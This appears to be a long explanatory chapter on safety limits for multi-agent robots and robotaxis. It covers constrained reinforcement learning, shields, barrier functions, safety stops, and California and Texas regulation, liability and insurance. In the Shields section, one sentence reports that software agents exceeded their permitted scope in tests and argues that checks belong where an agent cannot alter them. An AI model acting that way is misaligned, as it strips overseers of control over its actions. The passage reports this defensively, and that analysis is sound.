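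A sentence is easier for outsiders to read and challenge than a cost function. But "keep away from people" specifies no distance, so the language model's interpretation determines whether a robot may pass at half a metre or must stay two metres away. The person who wrote the sentence therefore sets only part of the limit, and may not know what distance the robots are using.

### Drivers who speed

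Methods that learn limits from demonstrations treat what experts do as evidence of what is allowed, so drivers who speed would teach a car to speed. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a limit only if every demonstration respects it. If 999 drivers stay below 100 km/h and one drives at 130, the learned limit cannot be lower than 130. Shah and colleagues' method has the same weakness, and they note that it can't infer, for example, a speed limit that experts occasionally break.

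Methods that tolerate some violations fail less abruptly, but they copy the experts' average behaviour. For learning from a single task, Kim and colleagues set the permitted cost to the expert's own cost. When the expert's actions included random errors, the program still learned a policy that was just as safe as the expert and earned more. Speeding is different because drivers tend to err in the same direction, so more data doesn't cancel out the error.

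Amazon's pickers worked faster on average than the company's ergonomists recommended. A program that learned its limit on work pace by observing them would have treated that pace as safe, because a recording of one shift does not show strain that develops over months.

Removing the speeders from the data would help, but it requires already knowing the speed limit. The best reply to the objection is that a designer doesn't need to learn a limit that is already written down. The designer can keep the legal limit as a fixed constraint and let observed behaviour tighten it but never loosen it. If the legal limit is 100 km/h and drivers do 115 on clear days and 70 in fog, the car's limit would be 100 on clear days and 70 in fog.

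This works for speeding but not for picking, because no law limits how many items a worker picks. Someone would have to choose which workers to learn from, and that person would be the specifier even if they never wrote down a number. Pickers who have worked for years without injury may be unusually resilient, so a pace that is safe for them could injure a new colleague.

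## Enforcement in software and hardware

A limit has no effect until something enforces it on the machine, whether a person wrote it or a program inferred it from experienced workers. Training can make a program less likely to choose a harmful action. A run-time filter can block the action after the program has chosen it, and a separate safety circuit can cut the power regardless of what the software does.

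### Lagrangian training

A fixed charge for each collision gave the two warehouse robots either too many collisions or too few deliveries. Lagrangian training lets the software adjust the charge, which then serves as a running estimate of the limit's shadow price. After each round, the software compares the average cost $C$ with the threshold $d$ and updates the charge $\lambda$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C-d)\}$$

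The step size $\eta$ sets how quickly the charge moves. In the warehouse, fast work gives 10 deliveries and 0.2 collisions per run, cautious work gives 6 deliveries and no collisions, and the limit is 0.1 collisions per run. With a step size of 10 and a starting charge of 0.5, the robots work fast for 20 rounds while the charge climbs by 1 each round. Once the charge reaches 20.5, cautious work scores higher, so they switch. With no collisions, the charge drops to 19.5 and they switch back.

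From then on the robots alternate between a policy with 0.2 collisions and one with none, and their average settles towards 0.1. An engineer who stops training after the wrong round therefore installs a policy with twice the permitted collisions. Neural networks usually change more gradually, though the charge can still overshoot.

Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, prove that for a method of this kind, the average cost over training exceeds the limit by at most the total rise in the charge divided by the product of the step size and the number of rounds. In the warehouse, the charge never rises by more than 20, so after 200 rounds the average is at most 0.11. They add that the result does not bound how many runs break the limit.

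They also tested what happens when the charge is badly wrong, using battles in the computer game StarCraft with eight units on each side. The cost was the number of units the team lost, plus its surviving units if any enemies remained when the battle ended. With no weight on cost, the team lost 5.3 units on average and won 63% of battles. When cost and reward had equal weight, it lost 1.8 units and won 97%. When cost had five times the weight of reward, the units avoided combat and won no battles, which gave the maximum cost of 8.

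### Constrained policy optimisation and MACPO

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) checks the limit before it changes the policy. Each update has four steps:

1. The program runs the current policy and measures its reward and cost.
2. It estimates how small changes to the policy would affect both.
3. It selects the change with the largest estimated gain in reward that keeps the estimated cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one.
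4. It tries smaller changes if that one fails a check against the collected data. If the policy is already over the limit, the program uses the update to reduce cost instead.

If the warehouse robots average 0.08 collisions against a limit of 0.10, and a full update would add an estimated 0.03, the program can make only about two-thirds of the update. The new policy has to stay close to the old one because the estimates come from the old policy's runs. Ji and colleagues note that the approximations in constrained policy optimization (CPO) still occasionally lead to bad updates.

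Two robots that learn at the same time can together exceed a shared safety limit. If the limit is 0.10 collisions and the team is at 0.08, each robot may make a change that adds 0.02, bringing the team to 0.12. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced MACPO, a method in which agents update one after another in random order. Each agent takes account of the changes earlier agents made, and larger changes leave it less room under its own limits.

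Gu and colleagues prove that, if the calculations are exact, every update keeps each agent's expected cost within its limit and never reduces the team's reward. Exact calculation requires comparing the old and new policies in every possible state, which is impractical for a neural network. The working version uses averages and approximations, so it can produce a policy that breaks a limit. A recovery step is then meant to bring the policy back within that limit.

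"Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation" defines each agent's cost as a function of the current state and that agent's own action. The cost of two robots entering an aisle together can therefore appear only in the state that results. The paper also introduced MAPPO-Lagrangian, which gives each agent its own adjustable penalties and is simpler to program than the paper's other algorithm, MACPO.

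#### Which robot should change?

A shared violation score measures how badly the team broke a limit but doesn't show whose behaviour to correct. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) illustrates this with three robots carrying one large load towards an obstacle. The best correction is for one robot to push sideways while the other two keep going. If all three receive equal blame, their corrections conflict and the load gets stuck.

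The method calculates how strongly each robot's action affects the worst violation in the run, and divides the cost in proportion. If the load goes 0.2 metres further into a forbidden zone and the three robots' influences are 6, 1 and 1, they receive costs of 0.45, 0.075 and 0.075. The costs still average 0.2, so the team's total does not change. In simulated transport tasks, the share of runs that were both safe and successful was 1.6 to 5.1 times as high as with other constrained methods.

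The calculation measures the size of a robot's influence but ignores its direction. A robot that pushed hard to keep the load away from the obstacle could receive the largest share of the cost, and the system would have to learn from later training that the action had helped. The method also needs a model of how every action moves the load.

### What the benchmarks show

In 2021, Gu and colleagues tested their two methods on simulated robots in which separate agents controlled the limbs. Both methods quickly reduced the penalties for entering unsafe areas to about zero. HAPPO, an unconstrained method, earned at least as much reward on every task but exceeded the safety limits.

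Later comparisons are less flattering to MACPO. Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, compared several methods on tasks where the robot incurs a cost for moving too fast. Their own method lets agents warn one another when they predict danger. These are averages across the tasks:

| Method | Cost at the end of training | Highest cost at any check |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, with no constraint | 525 | 855 |
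| MACPO | 6.9 | 79 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1.5 | 2 |
| Co2PO | 12.3 | 231 |

MACPO has a stronger theoretical guarantee than the Lagrangian method, but its safety cost peaked about 40 times as high. The comparison used only three random starts per method, and different settings might change the ranking. Co2PO earned more reward than either but far exceeded the safety limits early in training, which would be unacceptable if the robots were learning among people.

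A low safety cost can also mean that a robot has learned very little. Shmueli and Shperberg trained three methods on a simulated two-legged robot for a million steps each, with an average cost limit of 25. MACPO earned a reward of 207 at a cost of zero, MAPPO-Lagrangian earned 791 at a cost of 0.2, and their own method earned 2,527 at a cost of 16.6. Because a stationary robot never exceeds a speed limit, Shmueli and Shperberg attribute the near-zero costs to policies that had not yet learned to move.

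The method reduces the number of real trials by letting agents practise in a learned simulator. The simulator underestimated the real cost in 17 of 18 runs, by about a third in the two cases described in detail, so the method bases the penalty on costs measured outside the simulator. On a four-legged robot, the cost still reached 83 at one check before ending at 17.4.

### What a guarantee on average cost does not promise

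A limit on average cost allows individual runs to far exceed it, as in the warehouse example. These benchmarks also average over the agents, so under a limit of 25, one robot in a team of four could have a cost of 100 while the other three have none. Someone working beside that robot would face four times the limit.

Mestres and colleagues also write that Lagrangian methods and CPO generally do not guarantee safety throughout training. Engineers can train in a simulator to avoid harming anyone, but the measured average then describes the simulator. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, the same policy may cause more harm.

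The 2026 paper *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* reports a stricter measure, the share of agents that stay safe for an entire run. Even at a rate of 99%, a fleet of 100 robots would average one unsafe robot per run.

### Shields

A shield is a run-time filter that replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. The safety argument depends on the shield and a simpler backup controller, so it holds even if the learned program is too complicated to verify. Software agents exceeded their permitted scope in several tests in 2026, which is a reason to keep such checks where the agent cannot alter them.

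Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, describe a shield that checks whether the machine could still recover from a proposed action:

1. The learned program proposes an action.
2. The shield predicts where that action would take the machine, with a margin for uncertainty.
3. It predicts what would happen if the backup controller took over from there.
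4. If the backup would very probably bring the machine back to a known safe region without a breach on the way, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup takes control immediately.

The small risks at each step add up, so to keep the chance of a breach below 1% over 1,000 steps, the shield can allow a risk of 0.001% per step. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the whole run then stays within the overall limit if the machine starts in the safe region, the backup can keep it there, and the uncertainty estimates are sound. In simulated control tasks, the shielded programs had no breaches. Goodall and Belardinelli consider limits on average cost unsuitable for highly safety-critical uses.

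The safe region is harder to calculate for several robots than for one. Some exact methods divide the possible states into a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of quantities it tracks. If each robot has four quantities and the grid has ten values for each, one robot has 10,000 states and two together have 100 million. A backup that is safe for one robot may also endanger its neighbours, for example if the robot brakes in front of another that cannot stop in time.

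### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function works continuously, slowing a machine as it gets closer to a limit. Take a robot that must stay at least 0.5 metres from an obstacle. The barrier function $h$ is the distance it has to spare:

$$h = \text{distance} - 0.5, \qquad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

The condition on the right caps how fast the spare distance may shrink. With a rate constant $\alpha$ of 1 per second, a robot 2 metres away has 1.5 metres to spare and may approach at up to 1.5 metres per second. At 1 metre it may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second, and at 0.5 metres it must stop approaching. A robot that starts 2 metres away and always approaches at the maximum allowed speed is 1.05 metres away after one second and 0.57 metres after three, and never reaches the 0.5-metre limit.

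The filter chooses the permitted action closest to the one the learned program requested. At 2 metres from the obstacle, it would cut a request for 2 metres per second to 1.5 and leave a request for 1 unchanged. The limit applies only to movement towards the obstacle, so the robot may drive past it faster.

The guarantee depends on the robot's brakes. If the robot can slow by 1 metre per second every second, it needs 1.125 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second, which fits within the 1.5 metres to spare. A rate constant of 2 would let it approach at 3 metres per second from the same place, where it would need 4.5 metres to stop. The engineer must choose a rate constant and top speed that the brakes can handle, or include braking in the barrier function.

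The robot also has to know where the obstacle is. If its measurements are 0.2 seconds old and it is approaching at 1.5 metres per second, the robot is 0.3 metres closer to the obstacle than it calculates. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, makes the related point that a suitable target can become outdated before a robot acts on it.

#### Dividing the allowance between two robots

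When the obstacle is another robot, the limit applies to the two robots' combined approach speed, which makes it a coupled constraint. Two robots, A and B, face each other 2 metres apart in a corridor and may close the gap at a combined speed of at most 1.5 metres per second. A requests 1.2 metres per second and B requests 0.6.

| Rule for dividing the allowance | A's speed (m/s) | B's speed (m/s) | Closing speed (m/s) |
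|---|---|---|---|
| Half each | 0.75 | 0.6 | 1.35 |
| 80% to A, 20% to B | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| In proportion to the requests | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Each treats the other as parked | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Equal shares waste some of the allowance because B does not need all of its half. The 80:20 split gives A everything it requested and halves B's speed. That might make sense if A is carrying urgent medicine, but it is unfair if the robots belong to rival companies and A's owner wrote the rule. Dividing the allowance in proportion to requests uses all of it but rewards exaggeration. If B's owner programs B to request 1.2 as well, B's share rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

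The last rule lets the robots break the limit and could cause a crash at higher speeds. If both robots request 1.5 metres per second, each filter allows it, and the gap closes at 3 metres per second. With the brakes described above, each robot needs 1.125 metres to stop, so together they need 2.25 metres. They have only 2 metres, so they collide while each is still moving at 0.5 metres per second.

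A safe division of the allowance can still end in deadlock. As the gap shrinks to 0.5 metres, the total allowance falls to zero, and so does each robot's share. Neither robot can then advance unless the other backs away, and a filter that stays as close as possible to the requested action will stop both rather than reverse either. To break the deadlock, a planner could give A an allowance of 0.3 metres per second and B an allowance of −0.3, so that B reverses while A advances. B loses progress, and it cannot reverse if a third robot is right behind it.

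Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Models to the Rescue*, tested this kind of intervention in simulation. They designed 20 rooms in which five robots with a learned barrier controller always got stuck without help, and none reached its goal. The robots had to stay within communication range of one another, so one stuck robot held up the rest.

When the robots' average speed fell too low while still far from their goals, a language model chose a leader and a series of points for it to drive through, and the others followed. The barrier controller still blocked unsafe movements, so a bad suggestion from the model should waste time rather than cause a collision. In complex layouts, the robots reached their goals more often with this help than with a conventional route planner.

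### Safety-rated stops

Filters run on computers that can crash, so industrial machines also have a simpler safety system that does not depend on the main program. A laser scanner, light curtain or emergency button sends a signal to a safety-rated controller, which stops the machine. Many of these controllers use two channels that check each other, and they also stop the machine if the channels differ.

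Engineers classify stops by when, or whether, they cut power to the motors. Category 0 cuts it immediately, category 1 cuts it after controlled braking, and category 2 leaves it on after braking. An immediate cut does not always give the shortest or safest stop, since a heavy arm may coast and a powered gripper may drop its load.

The guarantee allows for some failures. At performance level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, the safety function may fail dangerously less than once per million hours on average. For a fleet of 100 robots that each run 6,000 hours a year, this allows up to 0.6 dangerous failures a year. Such a failure injures someone only if a person needs protection before anybody notices the fault, so testing the stop function regularly reduces the risk.

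A safety-rated stop can work without predicting what the learned program will do, provided that a sensor detects the hazard and the machine has enough distance to stop. It cannot enforce a limit on something no sensor measures, such as the strain that accumulates in a picker's back over a shift. Stopping can also do harm, as it did when Waymo's cars waited in front of an ambulance.

### Traffic-signal conflict monitors

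American traffic signals have a separate device, called a conflict monitor, that prevents two streams of traffic that would collide from both having green lights. It reads the voltages on the wires to the lamps, so it catches a failed switch or a short circuit as well as a faulty command. A program card, often a physical board, records which signals may be on together. *GuideLight* (2024) marks eight permitted combinations in a standard layout with eight traffic movements.

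If conflicting greens persist for about half a second, the monitor disconnects the controller from the lamps and sets the junction flashing, usually until a technician resets it. Drivers must treat a flashing red light as a stop sign. The same would happen if a learned program requested green in every direction, because the monitor does not accept commands from the program.

The monitor can fail if a technician records the wrong combinations on the card. Its safe state also makes the junction work like one with stop signs, which handles far less traffic. This is a nuisance at one junction, but if a bad software update tripped the monitors at 200 junctions, traffic would slow across the whole city, as it did in parts of San Francisco when the power failed.

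#### Learned signal control

Reinforcement learning can adjust signals to the traffic without controlling every part of the signal cycle. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) tested this in a simulation based on measured traffic. The program chose only how long each green lasted, between 15 and 60 seconds. The order of the greens stayed fixed, as did the clearance intervals, the pauses that let vehicles leave the junction before the next green begins.

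Street trials are rarer. *GuideLight* claimed in 2024 that no signal controller based on reinforcement learning had been deployed in the real world, but the British company VivaCity had been trialling one at live junctions in Greater Manchester since 2020. In Britain, an outside system like this normally requests a set of green lights that don't conflict, and the roadside controller still enforces minimum green and clearance times. The learned program can therefore choose badly between the available greens but cannot shorten the pause that clears the junction. A trial at a few junctions can measure delays, but crashes there are too rare to show whether safety has changed.

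The fixed limits still permit some harm. With four greens of up to 60 seconds each and clearance intervals of 5 seconds, a driver on a side street could wait 200 seconds at every red light. A program that minimises total delay might cause such waits if the side street is quiet. *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (2025) proposes a Lagrangian method that builds practical constraints into training, but says it is uncertain how adaptive signals would work on real streets. Even with a limit on each junction's delays, several junctions could send traffic into the same full street.

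### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it guarantees | What it needs to know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian training | Long-run average cost near the limit, if the charge settles | Measured costs | The charge overshoots, or individual runs go far over the limit |
| CPO and MACPO | Expected cost within the limit after each update, in theory | How an update would change the cost | Approximations let through a policy that breaks the limit |
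| Shield | A high chance of staying safe for a set time | Predicted movements, a safe region and a reliable backup | The prediction is wrong, or another machine blocks the backup |
| Control barrier function | No breach, if the model is exact | Positions, speeds and braking ability | Old measurements, weak brakes or deadlock |
| Safety-rated stop | A stop when a sensor detects the hazard, with a low failure rate | The stopping distance | The sensor misses the hazard, or the machine stops somewhere harmful |
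| Conflict monitor | Conflicting greens last no more than about half a second | Which signals are compatible | The list is wrong, or the flashing junction causes long delays |

The benefit of combining these methods depends on whether they fail independently. If a filter misses one hazard in 100 and a safety-rated stop misses one in 100 of the hazards that get past the filter, the robot hits one hazard in 10,000. If both rely on a scanner that cannot see glass, the stop adds no protection at a glass door. Sensors that work in different ways, such as a laser scanner and a bumper that detects contact, reduce this risk, although the bumper works only after the robot has touched something.

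## Enforcement by regulators, courts and insurers

When filters and safety stops fail to prevent harm, such as a robotaxi delaying a patient's ambulance, regulators, courts and insurers can restrict the company responsible or make it pay. This gives the company a reason to prevent the next incident. The table lists their main tools for robotaxis in California.

| Tool | What triggers it | How fast it acts |
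|---|---|---|
| Emergency order to avoid an area | A message from an emergency official | The company must instruct its fleet within 2 minutes |
| Notice of noncompliance | An officer sees an apparent traffic violation | The company must tell the state within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent |
| Crash report | A crash that federal rules cover | Within days for serious crashes, monthly for others |
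| Report on immobilised cars | A car that someone has to retrieve or drive away | Every quarter |
| Permit suspension | A broken rule or an unreasonable risk | After 30 days' notice, or at once for an imminent hazard |
| Recall | A safety defect | Weeks or months, though a software fix can reach every car overnight |
| Fine or damages | A lawsuit or a settlement | Months or years |
| Insurance premium | Claims, or a change in expected claims | Usually at the next renewal |

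### California's rules of April 2026

Since 1 July 2026, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* has required robotaxi companies to answer their emergency telephone lines within 30 seconds. An emergency official beside a car must be able to reach remote staff through its intercom within the same time. Those staff must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Before these limits took effect, one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes during San Francisco's blackout in December 2025.

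The other deadline applies when an official orders robotaxis out of an area. The company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), cars inside the area must exit, and a violation may lead to permit restrictions or suspension. But the rule sets no time by which the cars must be gone, so the company could meet its deadline even if a car stuck in traffic stayed in the area for an hour.

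Police can now also issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The officer records the alleged violation, the time and place, the number plate and confirmation that the automated system was engaged. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car or gives it to a company representative, and the company must forward it to the DMV. The California State Assembly points out that police have no clear way to check whether the company has done so.

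A notice carries no set penalty, whereas a human driver would pay a fine and could eventually lose their licence. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* reports that the law also sets no punishment for companies that accumulate notices, so the DMV has to decide how they affect a company's permit. The DMV can demand video and sensor data about an incident and suspend a company that fails to respond.

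The DMV could previously only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now also reduce the number of cars in an area, bar them from certain roads or weather conditions, shorten operating hours or require a person in the car. A company can contest an immediate order at a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of a written request, but the order stays in force in the meantime.

The DMV's power to reduce a fleet suits problems that no single car causes, because the agency could cap the number of robotaxis in a district even if every car drove well. The rules do not specify how many stalls or notices would justify a cap, so a company cannot tell in advance when it would face one.

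### Enforcement so far

By June 2026, the DMV had taken action against only two companies, according to the California State Assembly. One was Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. Federal investigators found that the car's software had mistaken a tiny rounding error for a location error and shut down the driving system less than 2.5 seconds before the crash. Pony.ai lost its permit and recalled the three affected cars. The DMV reinstated the permit by late 2022 but required a safety driver in the car.

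In August 2023, days after California allowed the other company, Cruise, to run a commercial service around the clock, its cars froze at junctions and blocked emergency crews, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet because it did not want to stop the service altogether.

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved off and dragged her 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, after claims that the company had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to run cars in California without a human driver. The fines came later:

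- In June 2024, the California Public Utilities Commission approved a penalty of $112,500 for withholding information.
- In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports.
- In November 2024, Cruise agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000 for a false report to NHTSA.

All three penalties concerned what Cruise had told officials, not the injury. They totalled about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it ended the robotaxi programme in December 2024. General Motors attributed that decision to the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the suspension was not the only cause. Still, the suspension stopped Cruise's driverless service in California within 22 days of the crash, whereas the first fine took eight months.

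### SB 1246

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. Existing law did not require companies to send anyone to help when a driverless car crashed or blocked a road, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026) from Cal Cities, an association of the state's cities. In August 2025, a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into and move a driverless car stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Advances*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office.

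GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reprints the final text. Its main requirements are:

- **Local technicians.** A company must immediately dispatch someone who can move or tow the car when it learns that the car is obstructing traffic, or when an emergency official asks.
- **Warnings about fleet failures.** If a shared system disables a "substantial number" of cars in a city, the company must immediately tell the city where they are and what state they are in.
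- **Remote staff.** The company must have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every request for help, unless a wider telecommunications failure cuts off the cars.

The last two address coupled failures, in which one fault or one queue stops many cars. The telecommunications exception could matter at events like the fireworks on 4 July 2026, when many people in the crowd lost phone service.

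A city or county can sue a company for up to $5,000 each time it breaks the rules on technicians or fleet warnings, and up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes. The city or county keeps the money. The court must consider how serious the violation was and whether the company had done it before, and may also consider causes beyond the company's control.

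The 30-minute period starts when an official requests a technician, and it never starts if nobody asks. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance for 40 minutes and the crew asks for a technician after 15, only 25 minutes count, so the $10,000 penalty does not apply.

A fleet could also cause widespread delays without any car reaching the limit. In the earlier example of 800 robotaxis and 20 remote assistants, 320 cars were stationary at any moment, but each moved on after eight minutes. None would incur the $10,000 penalty, no matter how many ambulances they delayed together. The company would be violating the requirement to have enough remote staff, but SB 1246 sets no fine for that, so the DMV would have to enforce the requirement through the company's permit.

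Legislators weakened the bill considerably before it passed. An analysis from the California Legislature shows that they replaced a 10-minute deadline for technicians with 20 minutes in at least 90% of cases. The final law instead requires the DMV to publish guidelines on reasonable response times by July 2028. They also loosened a requirement for one remote worker per three robotaxis to one per five, then dropped it. For Waymo's worldwide fleet of 3,000 cars, one worker per three would have required 1,000 people on duty at a time instead of about 70.

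Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticized an early version of the bill for prescribing how companies should operate instead of how well their vehicles should perform. The criticism is fair for a fixed staffing ratio, since better software should need less human help. It applies less to the final law, which requires a prompt response but lets companies decide how many staff they need.

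### When a penalty deters

A company that considers only its own profit will obey a rule if

$$p \times F > g$$

where $p$ is the probability that it has to pay a penalty for a breach, $F$ is the size of the penalty and $g$ is what it gains from the breach. The economist Gary Becker made this kind of calculation standard in a 1968 paper on crime.

Suppose sending a technician immediately costs a robotaxi company $300 more than waiting until one is free. SB 1246 caps the penalty for the delay at $5,000. If the company has a 10% chance of paying the maximum, the expected penalty is $500, and sending the technician is cheaper. If the chance is 2%, the expected penalty is $100, and the company saves money by making the city wait. The penalty would then have to exceed $15,000 to deter the delay.

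Even when somebody notices a violation, the company may not pay, because a city has to prove the violation and decide that a $5,000 penalty is worth a lawsuit. SB 1246 will help by requiring companies to send the DMV records of their response times every quarter. But the DMV is only required to publish summary statistics for each company, so a city may need its own emergency call logs to prove a particular delay.

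When enforcement relies on companies' own reports, a company may be able to avoid a fine by leaving out the harm it caused. Raising the fine then also increases the reward for hiding the harm, so the penalty for a false report has to be high enough to outweigh that reward.

#### When a fine becomes a fee

In a study published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested a small fine at six of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late collections at those six centres roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. A likely explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping the staff waiting, but came to see lateness as a service they could buy.

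The experiment does not show that fines on companies backfire, because a robotaxi company may never have felt guilty about a breach, and a larger fine might have made the parents arrive on time. A stronger form of the objection is that a fixed fine deters less as the company's profit from a breach grows.

A regulator needs sanctions other than fines, such as reducing a company's fleet or suspending its permit. Otherwise, a company that can afford the fines can keep exceeding a limit on serious harm. Under SB 1246, a court can increase the penalty for repeated violations, but only up to the maximum. The DMV's power to restrict permits therefore matters more for a wealthy company.

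### Texas and the school-bus recall

Texas was more permissive than California for years and required no state permit for driverless cars. A 2025 law began requiring one for commercial services. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that new regulations require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight, after robotaxis blocked first responders. Companies certify that their vehicles can obey traffic law and stop safely if the driving system fails, but they do not have to log test miles in stages, as California requires. The state can restrict or withdraw a company's authorisation. Texas law bars cities from regulating automated driving.

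Texas traffic law treats the owner of an automated driving system as the driver, so a company can receive an ordinary citation. In autumn 2025, Austin's school district counted about 20 times that Waymo cars illegally passed its stopped school buses. NHTSA had already opened an investigation in October, after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus that was letting children off.

Waymo installed new software on its cars by 17 November, without any garage visits, and filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. Austin's school district reported further illegal passes after the recall, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

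The recall carried no fine. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and repair them free of charge. If it fails to do so, it faces civil penalties, capped at more than $130 million for a related series of violations. In California, it must also send the DMV a copy of its defect report on the same day, and the DMV may suspend the affected cars until the manufacturer has dealt with the recall.

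Citations work less well for a robotaxi fleet than for individual drivers. A fine may persuade a person to stop for school buses, but a robotaxi that passes a stopped bus will keep doing so until engineers change its software. A recall can correct thousands of cars at once, but a poor fix leaves them all with the same fault. Someone therefore has to check whether the cars stop for buses after a recall. In Austin, the school district noticed that they did not always stop.

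### The federal letter of July 2026

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. NHTSA called the inability to detect and respond to such situations a "functional insufficiency". The letter does not name any company or give the number of incidents.

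NHTSA did not define the term, but ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, defines a functional insufficiency as an incomplete specification or inadequate performance that creates a hazard, rather than a broken part. A car has one if its designers never specified what it should do at a flare, or if its cameras cannot recognise flares reliably. The term therefore covers the specification gaps described earlier, and a company cannot answer the complaint by showing that every component worked as designed.

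The letter imposes no penalty and sets no deadline for a repair. NHTSA promised to arrange meetings with developers by the end of July and said it would continue to use its enforcement powers against those that did not address significant safety concerns. The accompanying press release, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, adds that the agency has begun work on national competency standards and on its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017.

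Later federal steps have also been preparatory. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that the Department of Transportation published a national strategy on 3 September. The strategy creates no binding obligations, but the department plans to seek comments on performance standards for automated driving. A bill on emergency response that Kevin Mullin introduced in Congress on 3 August would require NHTSA to issue a final rule within two years. Legal 500 considers the bill unlikely to advance in the current Congress, though it could become part of a later transport bill.

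### Who pays when several companies cause one loss

Suppose the three robotaxis that blocked an ambulance in the earlier example belong to rival companies. Each company could argue that its car made no difference to the patient. Courts usually reject this argument when each car alone would have been enough to cause the harm. California courts ask whether each company's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The patient still has to prove that each company was careless or that its car was defective.

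The court then has to divide the loss. Suppose the loss is $600,000 in medical costs and lost earnings and $300,000 for pain and suffering, and a jury assigns 50% of the fault to A, 30% to B and 20% to C. The table shows what the patient can recover under each state's general rules.

| | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| All three companies can pay | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| A is bankrupt and uninsured | $750,000 | $450,000 |

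In California, the patient can collect the full $600,000 from any company at fault, which can then try to recover the others' shares, but each company owes only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. In Texas, a company generally pays only its own share of the whole loss unless it bears more than half of the fault. B and C would therefore pay $270,000 and $180,000, and the patient would not recover the remaining $150,000.

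California's rule protects the victim better but can be harsh on a company with a small share of the fault. It also gives companies a reason to care whether other companies on the same streets are safe and insured. Under the Texas rule, a company has less reason to cooperate on a shared limit, such as a cap on the number of robotaxis on a street.

Sometimes only one company caused the injury, but the victim cannot tell which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet from one of their guns hit his eye. California's Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could show that he had not fired that pellet. The reasoning suits robotaxis well because the companies have sensor records that an injured pedestrian lacks.

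People injured at work normally receive workers' compensation without having to prove fault, but usually cannot sue their employer for negligence. A warehouse worker crushed between two suppliers' robots could still sue the suppliers. Some losses that several systems cause together lead to no liability. If a hundred trading programs lawfully sell at once and cause a crash, an investor who sold at the bottom would have little chance of recovering the loss from the programs' owners.

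### Insurance

A right to compensation is of little use if the company cannot pay. California requires robotaxi companies to show that they can cover $5 million in damages through insurance, a surety bond or their own funds.

Premiums can encourage safety before a court decides anything. An insurer typically combines the fleet's own record with that of similar fleets, giving the fleet's record more weight as it accumulates more miles. Suppose similar fleets cost $5 million a year in claims, this fleet costs $2 million, and the insurer gives its own record a weight of 70%. Before expenses and profit, the premium is

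$$0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 5 = 2.9 \text{ million dollars}$$

If the fleet's average claims rise to $3 million, the premium rises to $3.6 million. The company therefore pays 70 cents of each additional dollar in average claims through its premium, and the insurer has a financial reason to ask what went wrong. An insurer can also demand safety measures as a condition of cover. A company that pays claims from its own funds bears their full cost, but no insurer examines its operations.

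Premiums reflect only harms that lead to claims. A driver who spends 20 minutes behind a stalled robotaxi is unlikely to make a claim, and so is a warehouse picker who treats a sore wrist at home. Past claims are also a poor guide to rare failures of a whole fleet. A company might have years of low claims before a network fault stops 300 cars during an earthquake. An insurer can ask how many cars depend on one network or one team of remote staff, then charge more or limit its total payout. The company or its victims have to bear any losses above that limit.
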